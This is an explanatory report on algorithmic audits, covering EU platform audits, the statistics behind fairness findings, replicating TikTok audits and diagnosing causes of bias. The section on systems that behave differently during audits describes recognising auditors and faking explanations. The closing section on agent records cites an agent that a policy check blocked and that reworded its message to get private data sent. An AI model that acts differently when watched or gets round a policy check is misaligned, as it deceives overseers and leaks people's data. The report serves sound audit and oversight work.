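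The disclaimers also make it easier for platforms to benefit from changing auditors. Platforms may change auditors freely, and some other EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence. Of the 19 services with two rounds of published audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert regards X's choice of BDO as suspicious because BDO could be expected to follow the industry guidance. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but X may have had other reasons.

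A later action plan for correcting X's infringements of the Act gives the company less freedom. An outside auditor will assess the changes, and X must fully implement any resulting recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act*. The board of national regulators had considered the plan's audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

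### Results across the platforms

In the first round of DSA audits, 18 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the exception. The second round covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Of these, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not published their audits.

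Progress is hard to judge from these totals, because a company can fix most of its faults and still receive negative opinions, as Google did. Results can also improve because auditors have become more lenient or withhold opinions. At X, the negative conclusions disappeared after the change of auditor, even though X had refused to do much of what FTI recommended.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round's reports on 1 December, before companies had published them all. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but only a regulator or a court can force a company to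 act on such a finding.

Most of the companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. They had not done this in the previous year's reports. Clear guidance from a regulator may therefore change what companies assess, although Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not show whether users are safer.

### Do documentary findings close more readily?

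X's replies to FTI broadly fit the expectation that companies will fix a missing notice sooner than a model that treats people unfairly. X accepted all three negative conclusions that called for fuller transparency reports and declined those on age checks, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Most of its other promises were to change texts, forms or internal manuals, though there were exceptions, such as a promise to build software that would recognise trusted flaggers automatically.

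Findings about documents appear easier for companies to accept, but companies do not always fix them sooner. Google's three unresolved negative findings all concerned published text, while most of the seven it had fixed since the audit period concerned how staff and software handled notices. After its first audit, Meta (2024) had already given Facebook Dating users a way to refuse recommendations based on their activity, but it had yet to resolve three findings that required more information in its transparency reports. Changes to documents can be slow even when nobody objects to them, because companies publish transparency reports on a schedule and translations can be numerous. YouTube had 23 policies that were each missing in two languages.

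None of this tests the expectation properly, because these audits produced very few findings about how a model behaves. Albert describes most of the first-round recommendations on risk as vague and procedural. For instance, auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. In Google's second audit, EY asked for better records of how the company scored its risks and for clearer wording of three risk statements. Google responded to the request about wording by restoring its 2023 version. A platform could follow all of this advice without changing what it recommends to users.

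Reports can also improve while the problem stays the same. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, yet the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest this finding. The reports themselves don't always improve. The campaign group EPD and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe recommended improvements after the platforms' first risk reports, but EPD's *The Digital Services Act* found "no meaningful evolution" in how the second set covered elections and public debate.

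## How reliable are the measurements behind a finding?

An auditor can point to a missing policy summary, but a finding about how a system behaves depends on a measurement. A company that acts on a bad measurement may spend months repairing something that works. This could easily happen with the invented hiring tool, which selected 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 19 of 50 from group B.

### Small samples

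The tool's impact ratio was 0.76, but another 250 applicants would have produced a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how different. Statisticians construct it by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a ratio they usually work with the natural logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and its sampling errors are more symmetrical on the log scale. The standard error, which measures the typical size of those errors, is:

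√(1/100 − 1/200 + 1/19 − 1/50) ≈ 0.19

The logarithm of 0.76 is about −0.27. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 0.52 to 1.11. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the tool selecting applicants from group B at about half the rate of group A to it slightly favouring group B. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) offers a method that works on the ratio itself. For these applicants it gives about 0.47 to 1.05, which also includes both a serious disparity and none.

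The tool may still be treating the two groups differently. A ratio near 0.76 fits the data better than a ratio of 1, and if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance only about one time in eight. The company has reason to investigate further, but it can't yet be confident that there is anything to fix.

More data would help, especially on group B, whose 50 applicants account for 87% of the variance (the square of the standard error). If the selection rates and the mix of applicants stayed the same, doubling the number of applicants would bring the upper end of the interval just below 1, but bringing it below 0.8 would take almost 14,000 applicants. So the company may learn quite soon that the tool really does select group B less often, but may never learn whether the true ratio is below four-fifths.

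An auditor is more likely to raise a false alarm if she compares many groups, picks out the two with the highest and lowest selection rates, and tests that pair as if she had chosen it in advance. Zhang and Chu (2026) used such a test in *Same Model, Different People* to audit as a working auditor would, but warned that it makes differences look more significant than they are.

New York City gives its auditors little guidance on these questions. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide to its hiring law, there is no set standard of statistical significance, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, that could be a group of 199 people. Ratios for such small groups are very noisy, so leaving them out avoids some false alarms, but it also means the audit produces no findings about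 those groups to act on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the interpretation of the evidence to the auditor, so two auditors could give a company opposite advice about the same ratio of 0.76.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

The calculation above assumes that the auditor knows each applicant's group. Often nobody does, because the law restricts collecting this information or because candidates prefer not to give it. American analysts often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

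P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is the group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The sum runs over all groups, so a person's probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. Six in every 10,000 members of group B live in the applicant's postcode, compared with one in every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is (0.3 × 6) ÷ (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1), or 72%. The analyst can use this figure as a weight or put the applicant in the most likely group.

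The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among members of the same group. This is often false, since relatives share surnames and tend to live near each other. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that BISG's errors are also strongly correlated with race, because the US census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, adds that the method reportedly performs worse for younger people, a weakness that would matter to a company that mostly hires graduates.

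Even random mistakes in assigning people to groups distort the result. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool puts 12 members of group B in group A and 12 members of group A in group B, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. The 50 people labeled "B" now include 12 whose chance of selection was 50%, so the group's expected rate rises from 38% to about 41%. The rate for those labeled "A" falls from 50% to just over 49%. The impact ratio rises to 0.83, and the unchanged tool passes the four-fifths rule. Xin and colleagues prove the general result that the figure for each inferred group is a weighted average of the figures for the true groups whose members end up in it.

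In practice, mistakes in inferred race are not random, and they can also make a gap look bigger. Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that includes first names on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black, but it labelled 32% of Black voters white. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the mistakes had been random, the measured gap would have shrunk to $1.71, but with the inferred labels it was $3.42.

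This is probably because the method tends to assign people to whichever group dominates their neighbourhood. It counts Black voters in mostly white, cheaper areas as white, and white voters in mostly Black, more expensive areas as Black. Premiums in this dataset can vary only with postcode, age and gender, so errors linked to place probably matter more here than they would in hiring. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters shrank slightly, so an auditor can't correct for this by assuming inferred data always err in the same direction.

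In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) found that BISG generally understates disparities, and proposed a correction. When they tested it on differences in party registration between racial groups, it reduced the error by up to 84%. The correction assumes that surnames have no connection with the outcome once the analyst accounts for race, location and other known characteristics. That assumption would fail for a hiring tool that reacts to applicants' names, which is a kind of tool an auditor would want to catch.

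Regulators disagree about whether to accept inferred data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rejected it for bias monitoring in British recruitment tools because providers generally could not show that their inferences were reliable enough. Providers could infer only gender, ethnicity and age, and these only in broad categories, such as white, Black and Asian, so they could not check for discrimination against disabled candidates or smaller ethnic groups. Many candidates also did not know that a company was inferring these characteristics, which is a legal problem as well as a statistical one. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) also bars inferred data from the city's bias audits.

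US lending regulators, by contrast, have used BISG to look for discrimination, and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) notes that Meta announced a BISG-based method to reduce racial bias in advertising as part of a settlement with two federal departments. The difference makes some sense because recruiters can usually ask about race, while American lenders generally may not, except in mortgage lending. Without inference, nobody could measure a disparity in those other loans.

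The ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. One provider of game-based assessments ran such a survey, then did an extra round of tests using the profiles of candidates who didn't answer. People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, but the company can at least count the missing answers, whereas it can't easily tell which of its guesses were wrong.

### Does the metric capture the harm?

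Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue in "Measurement and Fairness" that a measurement can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. As Zhang and Chu summarise the argument, nobody can observe fairness directly, so an auditor has to choose something observable to stand for it and then check that choice for reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one captures what it is supposed to capture.

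The impact ratio is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. An auditor needs to know only who applied and who got through, not who could have done the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) warns that equal ratios therefore don't guarantee fairness. For example, a tool might choose the best half of group A and a random half of group B. Its impact ratio would be a perfect 1, even though many of the strongest applicants in group B were rejected in favor of weaker ones.

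New York's metric for tools that give scores can also underestimate bias, as *Local Law 144* (2023) shows with theoretical examples. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose half of each group scores above it, but everyone in the upper half of group B is only just above. If the employer interviews the top 10%, it may interview nobody from group B, and the published ratio of the two shares will still be 1. The paper's examples don't show how often this happens in practice, but an auditor can avoid the problem by measuring selection at the cut-off the employer uses.

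An audit's result also depends on which groups it compares. Zhang and Chu tested AI models on mortgage applications, where the official data include a "joint" category for couples whose sex or ethnicity differs. In one test by sex, a model failed because of the gap between joint applications and those from women, though it passed when male and female applicants were compared directly. A lender who knew only that the model had failed might look for discrimination against women or men and find none.

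It is also unclear whether a test of a language model predicts discrimination in use. Zhang and Chu gave two open models short descriptions of real people and asked them, among other things, to classify who was employed, which, as they point out, is not a hiring decision. A model that does well might still discriminate when it reads whole CVs and writes summaries for a recruiter, and one that does badly might do no harm if recruiters ignore its advice. One result was close to meaningless because the smaller model, at the standard threshold, classed only about 70 of 75,763 people as employed, when almost half of them were. A model that selects almost nobody will pass any test that only limits the difference between groups' selection rates.

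### The same model with different arithmetic

Zhang and Chu's main experiment examined how the computer does its arithmetic, which auditors rarely report. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and companies often run large models with coarser rounding because it is faster and cheaper. They kept the trained model, the records, the threshold and the audit code the same, and changed how the computer ran the model.

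Small changes in rounding had little effect. One common setting changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one type of graphics chip and 39 on another, and the changed decisions were often for different people on the two chips. None of the audit verdicts changed in the main tests.

Heavier rounding had larger effects. In the employment test, the larger model selected 45% of people at full precision and 54% when it ran with 8-bit numbers. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which took the model from failing to passing under Zhang and Chu's 5-point limit. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too, with a gap of 5.4 points. It had passed largely because it was selecting more people. A company that saw only the two original verdicts might believe that switching to 8-bit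 numbers was an easy fix for bias.

These results are only mildly alarming, because the researchers chose the 5-point limit themselves and no configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. At the thresholds they had fixed in advance, every verdict that changed was borderline, meaning that the limit already lay inside the sampling interval. In the main group of models, changes in how the computer ran them altered 6 of 17 borderline verdicts and none of the other 43. The hiring tool's 0.76 is also borderline. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare in advance which configurations they will test, including the one the company uses. This takes little effort and would spare engineers from investigating a gap that exists only on the auditor's computer.

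### Repeating an audit of TikTok

Online platforms change constantly, so an accurate finding may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok chooses videos for its users, chiefly one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues.

The audit used pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically except for one factor, such as the user's apparent location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed their creators. Each account scrolled through 250 videos per session, for four sessions about a day apart. If the two feeds differed more than the feeds of two identical accounts did, that factor was probably influencing the recommendations.

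Repeating the audits took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The published descriptions omitted details such as how long to watch a video. Boeker and Urman's accounts had followed a sporting event that was long over. About a quarter of TikTok's items were now advertisements, and the structure of its web pages changed several times even during the new study. The platform banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

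The new results, from January and February 2025, differed from the old ones in several ways:

| | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on recommendations | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little extra effect beyond 75% of a video | Strong effect when an account watched a video four times over |
| Similarity of feeds for two identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
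| Share of videos that matched an account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

The choice of metric also changed the conclusion. Mosnar and colleagues first measured personalisation by the popularity of the videos, on the theory that a feed shows less popular videos as the platform learns a user's tastes. By this measure, the personalised accounts mostly looked no more personalised than the control accounts. When the researchers compared the videos' hashtags instead, they found that watching was the strongest influence. The apparent effect of location depended on how they compared the hashtags. When they measured the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, similarity across countries was mostly about a tenth of that between American accounts. The effect looked much smaller when they counted any two videos with at least one matching hashtag as similar, which gave figures of about 65%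 across countries and 80–90% between American accounts.

The new ranking of influences isn't very secure either. Most scenarios used only one pair of accounts, and in the comparison that ranked watching as the strongest influence, the feeds diverged by only one or two percentage points. TikTok's records, which the researchers requested under data protection law, were missing most of the likes and follows. Records for ordinary users who browsed through the website had the same gap, so the recommender may never have taken these actions into account.

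TikTok may have changed its software, its users may have posted different videos, or the earlier methods may have been faulty. In some earlier tests, for instance, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos. An engineer would need to know which explanation is right before changing anything. Mosnar and colleagues argue that findings are not actionable unless someone can reproduce them, because regulators could not check whether the platform had made the changes they demanded. This claim is too strong for findings that a company can confirm from its own records, but failure to reproduce a finding is a serious problem for outside auditors. The researchers recommend running audits continuously on several platforms, which would make it easier to distinguish changes in the software from changes in what people post.

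### Systems that behave differently during an audit

All these calculations assume that the system treats the auditor like anyone else. If a company can recognise an auditor's accounts or queries, it could give the auditor better results than it gives its customers.

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) explains why an audit that finds a violation is more reliable than one that finds none. Suppose a flight search site promises to list the cheapest flights first. A single list in the wrong order proves that it broke the promise. An auditor who finds no such list has only a statistical assurance, because no one can try every possible search. After 1,000 random searches without a violation, for example, the true rate of violations could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. If the site recognises the auditor, the auditor loses even that assurance,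 because the site can show them correct lists that other users don't get.

A company can also fake its explanations. It might say it rejected an applicant for lack of experience when the real reason was the applicant's race. Le Merrer and colleagues describe how to catch this by submitting two applications that are identical except for race and checking whether the decisions differ. This works only if the company doesn't notice that the applications are a test.

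Systems can also behave differently without anyone intending to deceive. TikTok's bans seem to have been ordinary measures against bots, and Mosnar and colleagues suspected that a faulty service for disguising the accounts' locations had triggered some of the bans. Such differences can make a system look better or worse than it is.

The best protection is to compare the audit with data from normal use. New York requires bias audits to use records of real applicants where enough exist, so the tool has already made its decisions before the audit begins. Outside auditors rarely have such records, though some ask users to donate their own. If an audit finds no problem but users keep complaining, closing the matter because of the audit alone would be unwise.

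### Waiting for certainty

Regulators and their critics argued for a long time over how certain anyone should be before acting on evidence of discrimination in American car lending. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing, in a case that relied on borrowers' inferred race. Republican staff on a House committee later called the bureau's work "junk science" in a published report. Critics doubted that guesses about race could support such large penalties.

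The critics' concern was reasonable. In Xin and colleagues' data, using inferred race overstated the gap between Black and white voters by more than a quarter, and an error of that size could send money to people who had lost nothing. A company that acts on a false finding may also damage a system that was working well. Xin and colleagues conclude that tests using inferred race should serve as a diagnostic tool rather than the definitive measure of discrimination.

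But waiting also harms people, mainly those who have no say in the decision. If the hiring tool's true ratio is 0.76, about six people from group B miss an interview in every round of 250 applicants. Proving that the ratio is below 0.8 would take about 55 rounds, by which time more than 300 people would have missed an interview. The company also controls most of the data that could settle the question, so if nobody acted until the evidence was conclusive, the company would benefit from not collecting the data.

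The alternative is to act in proportion to the possible harm. In principle, a company should take a step when the probability that the harm is real, multiplied by the harm the step would prevent, outweighs the step's expense and other drawbacks. A confidence interval doesn't give that probability, which also depends on what else people know about the system, so the company still has to use judgement. For the hiring tool, weak evidence is enough to justify asking applicants for their group directly, examining each part of the scoring, and having someone reread a sample of rejected applications from both groups. These steps would help even if the gap turned out to be due to chance. Retraining the model requires stronger evidence, and compensation or a fine requires even more.

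Severe harm can justify drastic action sooner. If an audit suggests that software is wrongly cutting off disabled people's benefits, the agency should probably stop the automatic cuts while it investigates, even if the sample is small. A wrongful cut could leave someone without money for food for a month, and that harm can't be reversed later the way some overpayments can.

In the United States, the legal risk of waiting has probably fallen. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the disparate impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied. It included the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule in that criticism. The opinion does not change how many applicants miss an interview, but it makes federal agencies less likely to pursue an employer over an impact ratio alone. State and city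 discrimination laws may still apply.

A company that decides to wait should write down what result would make it act, and by what date. Otherwise each inconclusive round of applicants can become a reason to wait for the next one.

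## Why does a finding often not show engineers what to change?

A finding usually describes a symptom. Suppose the hiring company waits for more applicants and the gap turns out to be real. Its engineers now know that the tool selects too few people from group B, but they can't find the root cause from the auditor's selection rates alone.

### Six causes of the same gap

A measured disparity may come from chance in sampling, past prejudice reflected in the training data, or the algorithm's design, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. After the company has ruled out chance, at least six explanations remain for the hiring tool's disparity. One is a proxy feature, an input that partly stands in for group membership.

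| Possible cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The tool learned from past applicants, very few of them from group B | Predictions are less accurate for group B and improve when engineers add more of its records |
| Badly chosen prediction target | The tool predicts whom past managers would have hired, not who would do the job well | Among people with equal scores, those from group B do better in the job |
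| Proxy feature | The tool marks down gaps in employment, which are more common in group B | A score rises when engineers remove the gap and change nothing else |
| Decision threshold | Many applicants from group B score just below the cut-off | The ratio changes a lot when the cut-off moves slightly |
| Interface | The application form cuts off long answers, which group B gives more often | The text that reached the tool is shorter than what applicants wrote |
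| Human use | Recruiters overrule the tool more often when it recommends someone from group B | The gap is wider in the final decisions than in the tool's recommendations |

Some of this evidence is hard to get. The company knows how well people do the job only if it hired them, so it can't easily check whether the tool was wrong about those it rejected.

The causes also overlap. The tool may penalise employment gaps because past managers did, in which case its reliance on this proxy feature results from the target it was trained to predict. If engineers remove the feature and the disparity remains, the feature may still have contributed, since other inputs may carry the same information. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) found that a disparity in US mortgage data stayed statistically significant after a predictor was removed.

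Proxy features can be hard to recognise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to strokes, but both are signs that a person sees doctors often.

How often people write about a cause of unfairness is a poor guide to what is wrong with any particular system. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which reviewed material from outside academic journals, counted 112 mentions of data and representation as a cause, 48 of model design and 8 of gaps in evaluation and transparency. Engineers may be tempted to start with the data, even if the fault in their system lies elsewhere.

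### The health-risk algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) is still one of the clearest diagnoses of a bias in a working system. The algorithm scored patients to help American health systems decide whom to offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically qualified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

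The symptom was that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers could look for the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as medical records and insurance claims for almost 50,000 patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so it could not be penalising patients directly for their race. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' later costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The algorithm therefore predicted cost, its target, about equally well for both groups, so a lack of data on Black patients was unlikely to be the cause.

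The problem was that the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the reason, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

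The researchers tested this explanation by training three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows who and what ended up in the top 3% of scores.

| Prediction target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
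| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The model that predicted total costs also shows that retraining on local data would not have solved the problem. Health systems that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have become a little worse at finding them.

The cut-off and the doctors explain much less of the bias. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients at every cut-off above the median, for example from 17.7% to 46.5% at the 97th percentile. Moving the cut-off would therefore not have removed the bias. Doctors corrected the bias slightly at most. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with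 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm's target from cost to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because both the new target and the test included health. The change was an experiment, and the researchers only hoped that the manufacturer would build a better target into a later version.

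The industry's usual tests would have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Checking for a distorted target need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a diagnostic method called AEquity to the same problem with a sample of only 1,024 patients. But the method compares possible targets, so someone must already have recorded a better one than cost.

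### What each kind of access can reveal

Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause because they knew what the algorithm predicted and what later happened to the patients. They did not need to read the model's weights, so auditors who ask only for "white-box access" may be asking for the wrong thing.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access to information such as its training data, code and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a similar distinction. The table combines the two papers' arguments with further points from the health case.

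| Access to | What it can help diagnose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Whether changing one input changes the result | Why the model learned to respond that way |
| Training data | Missing groups, distorted labels | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce many different models |
| Training procedure | A badly chosen target or objective | How strongly the choice affects the finished model |
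| System design without the weights | Where scoring, filtering and cut-offs happen | How each part behaves once trained |
| Weights and internal activity | Which parts of the model contribute to a fault | Why the developers made their choices |
| Outcomes and records of use | Whether the target matches the real need, and whether people change the result | Which part of the model is responsible |

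Around 2017, one of the objectives of Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Anyone who read the objective could have seen the weight and asked what effect it would have, whereas an outsider studying feeds would have had to work backwards from millions of posts.

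Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests offer little help with repairs. An auditor who can only send inputs cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it is responsible for a harmful answer getting through. Such tests mainly support training the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying fault in place.

In reply, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, accepts most of this but denies that it matters. On this view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system should work out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

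This is a good argument about what auditors should be paid to do, but someone still has to diagnose the problem. A black-box finding may be all a company needs if it has capable engineers who can see the whole system. The finding is much less useful if the company isn't interested, or if its engineers can't see the relevant part of the system either. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided most of the conflict of interest by finishing their analysis before they contacted the manufacturer and by working with it unpaid.

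### Testing pairs of inputs

Black-box tests can isolate some causes without anyone looking inside the model. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect can locate a proxy feature as well as expose a false explanation. Suppose the hiring company's engineers resubmit all 250 applications with the employment gaps removed. The tool now selects 24 of the 50 applicants from group B (48%) instead of 19, and 104 of the 200 from group A (52%) instead of 100. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.92, so the penalty for gaps accounts for most of the disparity.

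The test doesn't show whether the tool learned to penalize employment gaps from biased decisions or from a real connection between gaps and job performance. Engineers also have to suspect that gaps matter before they can test their effect, and some inputs are hard to change alone. For example, filling a two-year gap with an invented job also adds experience.

Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods for explaining individual decisions fail to identify causes reliably. The criticism applies most strongly to methods that estimate the importance of many inputs at once. Comparing a carefully controlled pair of cases, identical except for one change, gives better evidence, but only about the effect of that change.

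Paired inputs would have been little use for finding the bias in the health-risk algorithm. Race was not an input, so switching a patient's race would not have changed the output, and an auditor who ran only this test might have declared the algorithm fair.

### X's published code

In 2023, X first published much of the code that chooses posts for its users, and in 2025 it released a major update. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached either its source or something X had not released. Such audits are rare; a review they cite found that only one of 176 algorithm audits had inspected source code directly.

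They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something missing from the release. The most important is the ranking model, which runs on a separate service that X did not publish. It predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of 15 ways, such as liking or replying. The system then combines these predictions into a score using a set of weights. The code lists 30 weights, all with a default of 0.0, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers can't tell how much each predicted response affects a post's score.

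Even the visible numbers may not apply. By default, the code multiplies the score of a reply from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75 twice, leaving about 56% of the original, but X can override both factors.

Old code can also mislead auditors. In 2023 the system multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for other users. An auditor who found that paying accounts reached more people might blame these multipliers, but in the 2025 release they are gone or are in code that no longer runs. Verification is now one input to the hidden ranking model, so it could help a post, hurt it or make little difference.

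A paired test could settle this. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's verification switched on and off. X's engineers could presumably do this quickly, but outsiders can't query the ranking model. They can only compare posts on the live site, where authors, audiences and topics also differ. Researchers may be able to request the missing values under the Digital Services Act, and they can use the list of dead ends to decide what to ask for.

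Bekavac and Mayer studied only the released code, so they can't say which parts of it X runs. They did not analyse the rewritten version that X published in a separate repository in January 2026, so some of the dead ends may have changed. Their general point still holds. Studies of X's output can establish that a feed is skewed. Code can help show whether the skew comes from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or paid verification, but only if the release includes the important parts.

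### When another company owns the faulty part

Many organisations don't build the AI systems they use. An employer may buy a hiring tool from a vendor that built it on a third company's language model. If the auditor's finding goes to the employer, the employer can change the cut-off score, the application form or its recruiters' instructions. The vendor can change how it words its requests to the model and what it does with the answers. Neither can retrain the model or inspect its training data. Each company may also suspect that another caused the problem, and perhaps none has enough information to find out.

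Data can also come from third-party vendors. Verma and colleagues write that poor documentation leads to inaccurate labels, especially in vendors' datasets, and that developers often regard documenting their data as optional and too slow. An engineer who inherits a poorly documented dataset may be unable to find out who labelled it or what instructions they followed.

The hospital in the health-risk study was in a similar position, since only the manufacturer could change the commercial algorithm's target. But the hospital could have changed how it used the scores. In another simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues enrolled the same number of patients at each score level but chose those with the most predicted chronic conditions. The proportion of Black patients rose from 19.2% to 26.9%. This workaround leaves the fault in the product for every other customer, and the hospital needs enough data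 and skill to build a second model.

Diagnosis is harder still when the suspected fault lies inside a frontier model, because even its developer may be unable to trace it.

### When an AI agent leaves too few records

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as databases and email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and emails information it should have kept private. The log records the database query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent reworded the message, and that a person then approved it.

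Without a record of the steps that led to a failure, engineers can't tell whether to improve the check, stop the agent from retrying, or give the reviewer better information. If one agent passed the task to another, which used a third company's tool, the log may list only the last system involved. Several vendors may each hold part of the record.

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for a sound audit of an agent's action. The records must show what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the relevant policy, and who or what was responsible. They must also be protected against tampering. A single missing field can make it impossible to tell whether the agent broke a rule, even if the log is otherwise detailed.

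In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link the email to an approval, and the firm has lost the approval server's records for that hour, so nobody can establish whether a person approved it. Zhao also points out that a log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. The firm therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries.

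Keeping better records need not slow agents down much. In one system that Nian and colleagues describe, checking each action beforehand and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Reconstructing events without such records is much less reliable. One method that Nian and colleagues describe for doing so hides statistical signals in each agent's text, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only about 22–24% in a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers. Developers also have to build the signals in before anything goes wrong.

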